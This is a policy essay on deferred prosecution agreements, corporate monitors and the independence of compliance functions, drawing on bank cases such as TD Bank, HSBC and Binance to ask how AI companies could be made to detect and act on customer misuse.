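Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in October 2021 that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. That figure is the share of settlements that involve repeat offenders, not the share of settling companies that reoffend. If 1,000 companies had settled in the past and 15 of them were among the 100 that settled this year, 15% of this year's settlements would involve repeat offenders, but prosecutors would have caught only 1.5% of the earlier group again. That is still far more than the rate for companies in general, but companies with a record tend to be large, with more employees who might break the law and more investigators watching them.

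Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin's *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2021) found that repeat offenses by public companies had been rising, and that repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders and paid smaller fines relative to their revenue. This suggests that penalties are too weak for big companies, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of deferred prosecution agreements. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar companies that were treated differently for reasons unrelated to their conduct, and prosecutors don't assign agreements at random. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office counted 152 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements and found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether they worked.

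Prosecutors do sometimes act on a breach. NatWest Markets, part of a British banking group, pleaded guilty to fraud in December 2021 after prosecutors accused it of violating a 2017 NPA, and it had to accept a monitor, according to PubKGroup. The aircraft maker Boeing fared better. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had violated the DPA it had signed over the 737 MAX crashes, and the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the terms of the plea, and in May 2025 the department gave Boeing an NPA instead.

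In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports covering about $2 trillion in payments. Some concerned activity at HSBC and Standard Chartered while the banks were under DPAs. In 2013 and 2014, HSBC moved millions of dollars for WCM777, an $80 million investment fraud, and kept the accounts open for months after its own staff first reported them. HSBC said it had met its legal duties to report.

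The leak is better evidence about enforcement than about detection. A bank files a suspicious activity report when its staff notice something suspicious, so HSBC had detected the fraud but was too slow to act. The leaked reports were also fewer than one in 5,000 of those that financial institutions filed from 2011 to 2017, and they weren't a random sample. They show that suspicious money kept flowing through supervised banks, but not whether there was less of it than before.

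### The danger of destroying a company

Defenders of DPAs worry that prosecuting a company would harm people who had no part in the crime. The Los Angeles Times' *HSBC to pay $1.9 billion to settle U.S. money-laundering case* quotes Lanny Breuer, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division, as saying, "Our goal is not to bring HSBC down." Defenders usually cite Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with about 28,000 American employees that collapsed after prosecutors charged it in 2002 over its work for the energy company Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

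Andersen may be a poor guide to how a conviction affects other companies, because an accounting firm sells little besides its reputation and can't audit public companies after a conviction. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff studied publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and reported a higher profit for the last quarter of its 2026 financial year. HSBC might have been different, because a bank convicted of money laundering can lose its American license. In 2016, Republican staff of a House committee reported that Justice Department leaders had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute HSBC, partly out of fear for the financial system.

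Prosecutors can impose the same reforms through a guilty plea as through a DPA, which weakens the case for using DPAs to secure reforms. When TD Bank pleaded guilty, it also had to accept a monitor and rebuild its anti-money-laundering programme.

### Arlen and Kahan on imposed reforms

In *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution*, Arlen and Kahan argue that prosecutors impose reforms on too many companies. They think a company that neglects to police itself should normally face a higher fine instead, under rules that apply to every company and are known in advance. Prosecutors write rules for one company after the crime, often knowing less about the industry than a regulator does.

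They make one exception, for companies whose senior managers or directors personally gain from weak policing even though the company loses. Suppose better monitoring would cost a company $10 million a year and save it $30 million in expected penalties, but the executive in charge would lose a $500,000 bonus for overspending and expects to retire before any penalty arrives. Doubling the penalty would increase the company's expected loss without changing the executive's choice. TD's AML managers, who listed staying within a flat budget among their achievements, faced a mild version of this conflict.

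For such companies, Arlen and Kahan recommend either giving precise duties to named people, who know they will be held responsible for a failure, or moving responsibility to outside directors or a monitor. General promises to improve governance don't satisfy either recommendation. They also see little need for imposed reforms if the managers reported the wrongdoing before anyone threatened to expose it, if the company has since changed fundamentally, or if a controlling shareholder has the power and the incentive to make managers serve the company's interests.

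The distinction matters at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and staff calculated that income from scam ads exceeded any likely penalty. On those figures, tolerating the scam ads was profitable for the company itself, so Arlen and Kahan's argument supports a larger penalty rather than a monitor.

Their argument depends on fines being high enough, and the law often prevents that, as with the daily cap on TD's fine. When lawmakers have capped the fine well below the harm, imposed reforms may be prosecutors' best remaining tool.

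### Fewer monitors since 2025

In March 2025 the Justice Department ended a monitorship early at Glencore, a mining and trading company that had admitted to bribery and market manipulation. The department then paused other monitorships while it reviewed them, according to Reuters' *US Justice Department is reviewing corporate monitorships, sources say*. Officials told monitors to stop work, and companies and monitors argued their cases in separate meetings (Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Weighs Getting Rid of a Punishment That Companies Despise*).

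New rules for the criminal division followed in May. Galeotti (2025) wrote in *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* that agreements should now last no more than three years "except in exceedingly rare cases" and that prosecutors should regularly consider ending them sooner. Under these rules, HSBC's five-year term would need special justification. The division had already ended several agreements early.

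A second memo, Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, tells prosecutors to weigh four things before they require a monitor:

- the risk of another crime that would significantly affect American interests
- whether a regulator can do the job instead
- the state of the company's compliance program
- whether the company has tested its own controls

It also caps monitors' hourly rates and holds them to an approved budget. The limits respond to a legitimate complaint about cost, but a monitor who finds something unexpected must now get permission to spend more investigating it.

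Monitors have a conflict of interest too. The company proposes three to five candidates, says which one it prefers and pays the monitor, so a monitor that wants more of this work has a reason not to seem too harsh. The department makes the final choice, and the company must promise not to employ the monitor for two years afterwards, but other companies can still prefer a monitor with a reputation for leniency.

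In March 2026 the Department of Justice adopted one policy for nearly all corporate crime. It will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates and makes reforms, unless there are aggravating circumstances (Department of Justice). It also won't require a monitor for a company that reports itself and fully cooperates, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The policy resembles Arlen and Kraakman's lower penalty for companies that monitor and report. But it helps only companies that have found misconduct to disclose, so its effect on companies that avoid looking depends on how likely they think prosecutors are to catch them.

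The Justice Department's Fraud Section was overseeing 39 companies at the time of its report for 2025, and only six had monitors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review*. The other 33 reported on their own progress. The section also indicted three companies in 2025, after 15 years without a corporate indictment (JD Supra's *DOJ Fraud Section 2025 Year-in-Review*), so it has not become lenient in every respect. By October 2026, however, the advocacy group Public Citizen had counted 205 corporations against which the Trump administration had canceled enforcement actions it inherited (*Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants*).

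American authorities chose the consulting firm Guidepost Solutions as TD Bank's monitor in early 2025, and the Justice Department decided that April to keep it in place (Lynch, 2025, *US to keep AML compliance monitor in place at TD Bank*). The plea agreement provides for three years of monitoring and FinCEN's settlement for four, so the work should continue into 2028 or 2029 unless the authorities change the terms.

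TD spent $561 million on its American anti-money-laundering reforms in its 2026 financial year and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million in the next, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Its chief executive expects management to complete the planned reforms in 2027. The bank says it is now shifting its focus to checking that the changes work and last. This check matters most because TD's old programme also looked adequate on paper.

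### Finding an offense at an AI company

A deferred prosecution agreement requires a crime, and an AI company that misses its customers' misuse has usually not committed one. But American law makes it a crime for a bank to willfully run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme. In 2026 the American lender EagleBank admitted to that offense, and to letting a friend of its former chief executive carry out a check fraud, in a non-prosecution agreement that cost it $9.7 million (Law360's *EagleBank To Pay $9.7M In Latest DOJ Nonprosecution Deal*). Prosecutors would need some other charge against an AI company.

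| Possible offense | What prosecutors would have to prove | How well it covers under-detection |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report child abuse material | The company knew of the material and willfully didn't report it | Poorly: a company that never looked is safe |
| Breaking sanctions | It willfully served a barred person or country | Well, if staff ignored obvious signs |
| Fraud on investors or customers | It lied about something important, such as its safeguards | Well, if it claimed to run tests that it had stopped |
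| Helping a customer commit fraud | It knew of the fraud and meant to assist | Only if managers protected a customer they had identified |
| Accepting criminal proceeds | It knowingly took more than $10,000 of criminal money | Only for large customers it knew were criminals |

MoneyGram's first deferred prosecution agreement included a charge of aiding fraud because its staff had identified the corrupt agents. An AI company with equally clear internal warnings about a reseller could face the same charge.

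Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the test the Supreme Court described in 2011, a person must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who stops an investigator from opening one suspicious customer's file might meet that test. Most under-detection comes from decisions like cutting the budget for finding unknown abusers, which probably would not meet it, because believing that some customers are criminals is different from believing that a particular customer is one.

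Since September 2025, British law has made a large organization criminally liable if an employee, agent or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. An ordinary customer isn't an associate, so an AI provider wouldn't be liable under this law for fraud by a scammer with an API account, but it might be liable for fraud by a reseller acting on its behalf.

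No AI developer is publicly known to have signed a deferred prosecution agreement over misuse by its customers. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach under civil law in 2024, when it barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from selling a tool that could generate fake customer reviews. The commission withdrew the order in December 2025.

### Terms that would help

If prosecutors did have a charge, the case for a monitor would be stronger at an AI company than at most banks. Under the 2025 memo, prosecutors are to consider whether a regulator can do the monitor's job, and no regulator routinely inspects how American AI companies detect misuse. But a three-year agreement would outlast several generations of models, so terms that required a particular classifier would soon be out of date. Requiring results and letting the company choose its tools would be better.

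The most useful term would be regular testing of accounts below the alert threshold, including those far below it, with the monitor choosing the sample. Suppose 10 million accounts have raised no alert, and the monitor's team reviews 2,000 of them at random and finds 10 abusers. The best estimate is 50,000 missed abusers, although sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 24,000 to 92,000. That estimate is imprecise, but a count of bans can't be used to estimate how many abusers were missed.

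The monitor would have to read private conversations, most of them innocent, and would have none to read for customers with zero data retention. The agreement could instead let the monitor test the safeguards on those accounts with planted attacks. It would have to permit this explicitly, because the provider may have promised those customers that nobody would store or read their data.

Prosecutors could also require the company to record how long each customer stayed active after reviewers decided to ban them, and to forfeit the revenue from that period. Forfeiture would remove the gain from delays like TD's in closing accounts, but it might tempt managers to postpone ban decisions, so the monitor would need to check how long alerts waited for review.

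At the end of an agreement, the Justice Department already makes company leaders certify, under penalty of law, that the compliance program works. An agreement with an AI company could require its chief executive to certify the test results and staffing figures every year. This would give a named person a precise duty, as Arlen and Kahan recommend. The agreement should also require a public summary of the miss rate and the time taken to close accounts, because a court following the HSBC decision would probably leave the monitor's full report sealed.

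## What makes a compliance function independent

A monitor leaves after a few years, so lasting reform depends on the company's own compliance function, the staff whose job is to see that it follows the law and its own rules. Companies routinely describe these staff as independent. An outsider can test that description with six questions:

- Who appoints the head of the function, and who can dismiss them?
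- To whom does the head report?
- Who sets the budget?
- What does the staff's pay depend on?
- Which records can they see?
- Can they stop a sale or close an account when the sales department objects?

Each of the bank cases involved a different question from this list. TD Bank's anti-money-laundering (AML) managers had a budget that hardly grew, Danske's Estonian staff answered to the managers whose customers they were checking, and MoneyGram's fraud department could only recommend that the company drop a corrupt agent.

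Four sets of rules deal with at least some of these points. American regulations require a bank's board to appoint an officer to run its anti-money-laundering programme. *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) sets out broader principles agreed by banking supervisors from many countries, and the Basel Committee still lists it as current. Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to the largest online platforms and search engines. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes a safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is voluntary for companies that make these models.

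### Appointment, reporting and dismissal

In the United States, a bank's board must appoint an AML officer and make sure the officer has authority, independence and resources, according to FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, the bank regulators' joint guidance for their examiners. The officer reports to the board regularly, including on the suspicious activity reports (SARs) the bank has filed. The guidance gives the board no special role if executives want to dismiss the officer.

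The Basel principles add a little protection by saying that when a head of compliance leaves, the bank should tell both its board and its supervisor why. The bank can still dismiss the officer, but the supervisor can then ask the officer for their own account.

Article 41 is the strictest on this point. The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's "management body", usually its board, and the company can't remove the head without that body's prior approval.

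Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a board's approval to remove the head of compliance. This protects the head only if the directors want to hear bad news, and it adds little at a company like Meta, where the chief executive also controls most of the votes. The article doesn't protect an investigator two levels down, who is more likely to find the misuse.

The Basel Committee accepts that some compliance staff will work inside business units and report to the managers there, provided they also report to the head of compliance. Working inside a unit teaches them more about its business. But if the unit's manager writes their annual reviews, also reporting to the head of compliance may do little to protect their independence.

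### Budget, pay and access to records

All four sets of rules call for adequate resources, but none gives a formula for how much is adequate. The EU code, unusually, includes computing power along with staff and money. This is relevant to AI companies because running misuse classifiers takes chips that could otherwise serve paying customers.

FinCEN's *Advisory to U.S. Financial Institutions on Promoting a Culture of Compliance* (2014) warned banks that understaffing can lead to badly designed alerts, wrongly dismissed alerts and long backlogs. TD Bank went on to have many of these problems for years, so a general warning was too easy to ignore. The ratio of detection spending to usage would be harder to ignore. If a company's usage triples while its detection budget rises by 20%, it is spending 60% less on detection per unit of usage, and the board can see that without understanding the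 technology. A falling ratio is only a warning sign, since better software can do the same work for less money.

The Basel Committee objects to paying compliance staff according to the results of the business line they check, but it generally accepts pay that depends on the results of the whole bank.

Many employees at AI companies hold shares, so their wealth depends on the whole company's results. Suppose a misuse investigator has $3 million in shares of a company worth $2 trillion with revenue of $68 billion a year, roughly the figures investors have discussed for Anthropic. If the investigator closes an account that pays $10 million a year and the share price falls in proportion to revenue, the investigator loses about $440, which is a weak reason to spare the customer. But if the head of the team has the same stake and sets a threshold that removes the 6% of revenue that comes from rule-breakers,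 the head loses $180,000. The Basel rule therefore seems reasonable for decisions about single accounts, but too lenient for decisions about thresholds and budgets.

Under the Basel principles, compliance staff can speak to any employee and open any file they need without waiting to be asked. Article 41 guarantees access to the board but doesn't mention files. At an AI company, customer contracts may matter more than internal rules. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the company doesn't store conversations, so the head of a misuse team can't read them later, regardless of whom they report to.

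### Power over a customer's account

FinCEN's 2014 advisory, issued less than two years after MoneyGram's first settlement, comes closest to giving compliance staff power over a customer. FinCEN told money-transfer companies that the sales unit should have no "express or implied authority" to veto an agent's removal on the grounds that the agent brings in business.

When Meta's enforcement team wanted to close Chinese accounts, it first checked that colleagues responsible for ad growth wouldn't object. Those colleagues had something like a veto, even if no policy gave them one.

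FFIEC's *Program Structures* recommends that banks involve compliance staff in decisions to end customer relationships and have an objective process for resolving disputes between compliance staff and business managers. It doesn't give compliance staff the final decision. If it did, staff who lose nothing when the company bans an honest customer might ban too many of them. But the process isn't objective if the person who settles the dispute has a revenue target.

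| Question | US banks | Basel principles | Article 41 | EU code for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Board appoints | Board and supervisor learn why the head left | Board must approve removal | No specific rule |
| Reporting | To the board and senior management | To senior management, with direct access to the board | Directly to the board | Board oversees; a senior executive monitors the risks |
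| Budget | Board ensures access to resources | "Sufficient" resources | Board ensures adequate resources | Board oversees staff, money and computing power |
| Pay | Compliance goals should affect pay across the bank | Not tied to the business line being checked | General duty to prevent conflicts of interest | Incentives should discourage excessive risk |
| Records | Access to information | Any file needed | Not mentioned | Access to information |
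| Closing an account | Involved in the decision; sales should have no veto over agents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Under the EU code, the executive who monitors the gravest risks must not also run the core business that creates them, such as research or product development. But the code deals with catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so ordinary fraud mostly falls outside it. The code is also optional, since a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

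American regulators plan to intervene less in how banks run their anti-money-laundering programmes. Under an April 2026 proposal, if a bank has properly established its programme, regulators could bring certain actions against it only for the most serious deficiencies (FinCEN, 2026). The compliance officer would have to be based in the United States and accessible to regulators (McDermott, *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*). The Federal Reserve proposed similar changes in July, and the rules were still proposals in late October (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026).

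If regulators adopt these proposals, compliance officers will find it harder to get more staff by warning executives about the next examination. But regulators also say they want to judge programmes by their effectiveness, which could help officers who would rather test for missed crime than complete paperwork.

### ChatGPT and Article 41

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, according to Hajdari (2026), *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, and the threshold is 45 million. The designation makes OpenAI subject to Article 41, but the company has until the end of December to comply, according to PPC Land (2026).

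It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the declared figure counts people who use ChatGPT's search function, while most conversations don't necessarily involve a web search. They argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The API, which businesses pay for by the token, looks even less like a search engine, so Article 41 probably won't cover most misuse by OpenAI's business customers.

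Two details weaken the protection further. The Commission lists OpenAI Ireland Limited as ChatGPT's main establishment in the EU, so the board that hears the compliance officer's warnings may be a subsidiary's board with little control over budgets set in San Francisco. The text published by the Council of the EU (2022) also requires very large platforms, but not very large search engines, to report how many people they assign to content moderation. As a search engine, ChatGPT is therefore exempt from one of the few requirements that would let outsiders compare staffing with usage.

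Article 41 already applied to Grok before ChatGPT's designation, because Grok is built into X, which the Commission designated in 2023. The head of compliance at a designated platform must make sure that the company identifies and reports its serious risks, but X left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports. Either the compliance function missed one of the platform's most obvious dangers, or its warnings had no effect. Either way, the legal requirement for independence didn't produce a competent risk report.

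Enforcement is also slow. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, almost exactly two years after designating it. At the same pace, a penalty for OpenAI would come in the second half of 2028.

### Risk officers before the 2008 crisis

Researchers have tested whether independence makes a difference by studying banks' risk officers, who try to stop their colleagues from taking dangerous financial bets. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected data on about 70 of the largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. They combined several facts about each bank into a single index of how strong and independent its risk management was:

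- whether it had a chief risk officer, and whether that person was an executive
- whether the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had banking experience
- whether that committee met more often than those at other banks

The index includes pay as a sign of a risk officer's standing. An officer who earns a small fraction of what the chief executive earns will probably struggle to overrule a profitable trading desk.

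Banks with a higher index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and higher stock returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as a bank's average stock loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was followed by lower tail risk in the next.

Cautious banks may both give their risk officers more power and make safer loans. In that case, the index would predict smaller losses even if the risk officer never stopped a deal. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by following the same banks over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks. This method doesn't help if a new chief executive makes a bank more cautious and promotes the risk officer in the same year.

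*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, 2012) looked at reporting lines more directly. It found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive had higher stock returns and return on equity during the crisis. The study has the same weakness, because banks choose their own reporting lines.

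A bank's risk officer protects the bank's own money, but most victims of AI misuse are outside the company. These studies suggest that a stronger risk officer makes managers take the company's own losses more seriously. They give no reason to think that the officer would make the company spend money to protect outsiders, since doing so would reduce its profit. Compliance staff can do more than risk officers only when the law or the company's own rules require the company to prevent harm to outsiders.

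### Binance's investigators

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, had a chief compliance officer for most of the years in which it broke the law. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transfer business, failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and violating sanctions. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to a related charge and stepped down as chief executive.

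The company gave its largest customers special treatment. After announcing in 2019 that it would block Americans, it helped its most valuable American traders hide their locations so they could keep trading. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, also described instructions for staff to tell VIP customers about police inquiries. Staff were supposed to mention the investigation without telling the customer to run, because a big trader "will get the hint".

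After the plea, Binance accepted outside monitors and promised to reform. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Binance's compliance investigators had since found that more than $1 billion had flowed through the exchange to entities tied to Iran between March 2024 and August 2025. The investigators documented their findings in internal reports, and Binance fired at least five of the investigators starting in late 2025, according to Fortune's unnamed sources. In March, Fortune (2026) added that a close commercial partner in Hong Kong had reportedly helped with the transfers. It also described activity in a VIP account that a former federal prosecutor called "an immediate escalation trigger".

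The New York Times reported that Binance disciplined at least four investigators for allegedly mishandling confidential customer data, shortly after they reported $1.7 billion in crypto flows to Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives dismantled the investigation weeks after Zhao received a presidential pardon in October 2025. Binance denies dismissing anyone for raising compliance concerns or reporting possible sanctions violations, according to The Block's *Binance denies firing investigators over reported $1.7 billion crypto flows to Iran*. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened an inquiry in February (Weiss, 2026).

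Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right. Investigators handle confidential data every day, so some of them may well have mishandled it, but that also makes mishandling an easy accusation for a company to make against someone it wants to remove. A rule that protected only the head of compliance would not have helped these employees. The Basel Committee recommends that all compliance staff be able to report problems without fear of retaliation, but investigators need a way to enforce that protection through an outside body.

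If Fortune's account is right, Binance's detection had improved a great deal since 2023. Its own staff found the transactions and traced them to Iran. The reported failure came afterwards, when the people who found them lost their jobs, which would also discourage the remaining investigators from looking as hard.

### The case against a separate department

In *Creating a Culture of Compliance* (2014), Michele DeStefano argues that separating compliance from the legal department may not make companies behave better. American authorities had been urging companies to move compliance from the general counsel, the company's top lawyer, to an officer who reports separately to the board. But a general counsel already has the chief executive's attention, and employees bring legal questions to the lawyers. In her view, a new department may have less influence, learn of problems later, and spend its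 time on training courses and forms.

Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that many compliance structures serve mainly to impress courts and regulators. If a judge gives a company credit for having a compliance department, the company will create one whether or not it works.

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), a study of 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, risky kinds of derivatives. Pernell and colleagues think that other managers policed risk less once it had become somebody else's job, and that risk officers themselves favored derivatives as a way to increase returns. This seems to conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli's result, but they also measured how much standing the officer had, while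 Pernell and colleagues looked only at whether a bank had appointed one. A risk officer with little standing could plausibly be worse than none if other managers police risk less as a result.

A compliance team at an AI company can miss misuse if it is isolated from the rest of the company. A reviewer who knew the rules but not the product might have approved the Chinese dating apps built on Claude, because their instructions looked like ordinary role-play. Misuse investigators need to work closely with engineers and sometimes with sales staff, who may know what a customer's business does.

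An independent compliance function can still work closely with the business units it oversees. The Basel Committee expects this cooperation, and treats independence as a safeguard for when compliance staff and business units disagree. An investigator can work with the product team every day while someone outside that team sets the investigator's pay and decides disputes.

DeStefano's objection is also mainly to taking compliance away from the lawyers, so it is weaker against taking it away from sales. Lawyers have a conflict too, because a general counsel has to defend the company in court and may advise against below-threshold tests whose results could become evidence against the company. A company can answer the charge of box-ticking only by measuring results, such as how much misuse its reviewers find in accounts that raised no alert.

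### Misuse teams at AI companies

Anthropic's Safeguards team combines policy, enforcement, engineering and threat intelligence. OpenAI has a team of investigators who write its threat reports. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which publishes the company's research on misuse of Gemini, is part of Google Cloud, the division that sells Gemini to businesses. This arrangement may be practical, because the same specialists defend cloud customers from hackers, but it puts those specialists under managers with sales targets.

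None of the three companies is known to have published who sets its misuse team's budget, how that team's pay is calculated, or who has the final say when an account manager objects to a ban. Outsiders therefore can't answer most of the six questions. The companies have published far more about their boards.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. It also oversees safety practices more generally, so it could ask how much misuse OpenAI fails to detect. It is not known to have ordered the company to close a customer's account or spend more on detection.

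Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works mostly through appointments. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. Shareholders who think the company bans too many customers therefore can't vote those directors out. A founders' company holds a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

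Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust is better suited to governing the company than to keeping its AI safe. He was writing about AI risk in general, but the trustees' distance from daily decisions is an even greater problem when the risk is customer misuse. If an account manager persuades a team leader to keep a suspicious customer, the trustees will probably never hear about it. They could replace directors after a scandal, but they have no known power to set a detection threshold.

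Anthropic also expects to be a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which don't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors or an independent committee on executive pay. The trust may provide enough independence without those requirements, but that independence would depend on Anthropic's own arrangements rather than Nasdaq's rules.

OpenAI has shown that safety staff can stop a launch. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Giving up a planned flagship model is expensive, so this is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put commercial interests first.

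Vetoing a launch is much easier to organize than vetoing a sale. A company releases a few major models a year, and a committee can study each one before any customer depends on it. But the company makes thousands of decisions about accounts every day, most of them by software. Delaying a model mostly delays revenue, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, while a banned customer may leave for good. The company would have to give the veto over accounts to people well below the board and protect them when they use it on a large customer.

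The closest public examples involve whole groups of customers. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, which an executive told the Financial Times would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. In June 2026, Anthropic overrode existing zero data retention (ZDR) contracts for its most capable models. Senior management made both decisions. They show that Anthropic will sometimes give up sales for security reasons, but not what happens when a single investigator wants to ban a customer who spends $50 million a year. No AI company has published a rule like FinCEN's that bars sales staff from vetoing compliance decisions.

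### Protection for staff who object

Most whistleblower laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, so they may not protect those who report that their company looks too little for misuse, which is usually legal. Current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic raised this problem in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter. They asked companies to let staff take concerns about risk to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to promise not to retaliate.

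OpenAI employees had a financial reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. The law might protect an investigator who reported that managers were ignoring evidence of biological weapons work, but probably not one who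 complained that the company was sparing a large romance-scam operation. Even if the scams cost thousands of victims more than $1 billion in total, the losses wouldn't come from one incident.

In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. That helps with risks the act regulates, but the act contains no general duty to find scammers.

Bank employees are better off because American law requires banks to run an adequate anti-money-laundering (AML) programme, so an employee who reports a badly underfunded one is reporting a possible violation. A federal programme can also pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what the government collects in a successful case worth more than $1 million.

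Securities law may offer AI employees something similar. Anthropic has told investors how much of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules. An employee with evidence that the company had knowingly misstated the figure could report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can pay awards in the same range and prohibits companies from obstructing such reports. But an employee who thought the figure was accurate, and that the company had searched far too little for violations, would have a much weaker claim.

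## Separating misuse detection from revenue

Whistleblower protection helps only after an employee has noticed a problem and decided to risk their job over it. Structural separation works earlier, by taking control of detection decisions, budgets or pay away from people who gain from the revenue. It has to overcome the incentive shown in the earlier worked example, where ten more points of detection left the company $177 million worse off, mainly because it gave up $170 million of profit on rule-breakers.

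### Reviewers who can't see the bill

A provider could hide an account's spending and its account manager's notes from the person who reviews an alert. The reviewer would decide only whether the customer broke a rule. For a large account, someone else could plan the closure to give honest users who depend on the account time to move, but couldn't overturn the finding.

This keeps the reviewer from considering the $170 million, although the company still receives it. It would help against under-enforcement of the kind MoneyGram practiced. It would have little effect on where managers set a detection threshold, because they know roughly what the threshold costs.

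In 2013 Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues reported an experiment suggesting that knowing who is paying can affect expert judgment. About 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored the same offenders' files. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than those who believed they were working for the defense, even though none of them had a sales target. The gap was smaller on a scoring form that left less to judgment, so a written checklist might help account reviewers too.

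Hiding a customer's bill from misuse reviewers works imperfectly because they can infer its rough size from usage. An account that sends 50 million requests a month is obviously valuable, and reviewers often need that number to tell a scam ring from a hobbyist. Hiding the bill probably works best for mid-sized customers, whom reviewers wouldn't recognize.

### A budget that grows with usage

A board could set detection spending at a fixed sum per billion tokens, so that executives couldn't save money by letting detection fall behind usage. Tokens are a better base than revenue because they track the amount of traffic to check. If a provider halves its price and usage triples, revenue rises by only half while traffic triples.

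The budget rule changes the cost term, c(d). Managers have to spend the extra $20 million on detection anyway, so that expense no longer discourages them from looking harder for misuse. Looking harder would still leave the company $157 million worse off, so a budget rule could fix a problem like TD Bank's while barely reducing the conflict over revenue.

The bank cases show what can happen without such a rule, but they don't show that the rule works. The OCC is funded by fees that rise with the assets of the banks it supervises. It still took about ten years to uncover U.S. Bancorp's limits on alerts.

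Although spending is easy to verify, a company could just as easily misdirect it by relabeling other safety work as misuse detection or by paying for more automatic scans whose alerts nobody reads. A fixed spending rate also becomes wasteful as software improves, so the board should be able to lower it, but only when tests show that the company isn't missing more misuse.

### Pay without a sales target

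A company could stop tying pay to sales results for its investigators and for the managers who set their thresholds and budgets. The company's financial incentive would stay the same, but the pay of the people making the decisions would no longer depend on the margin, m.

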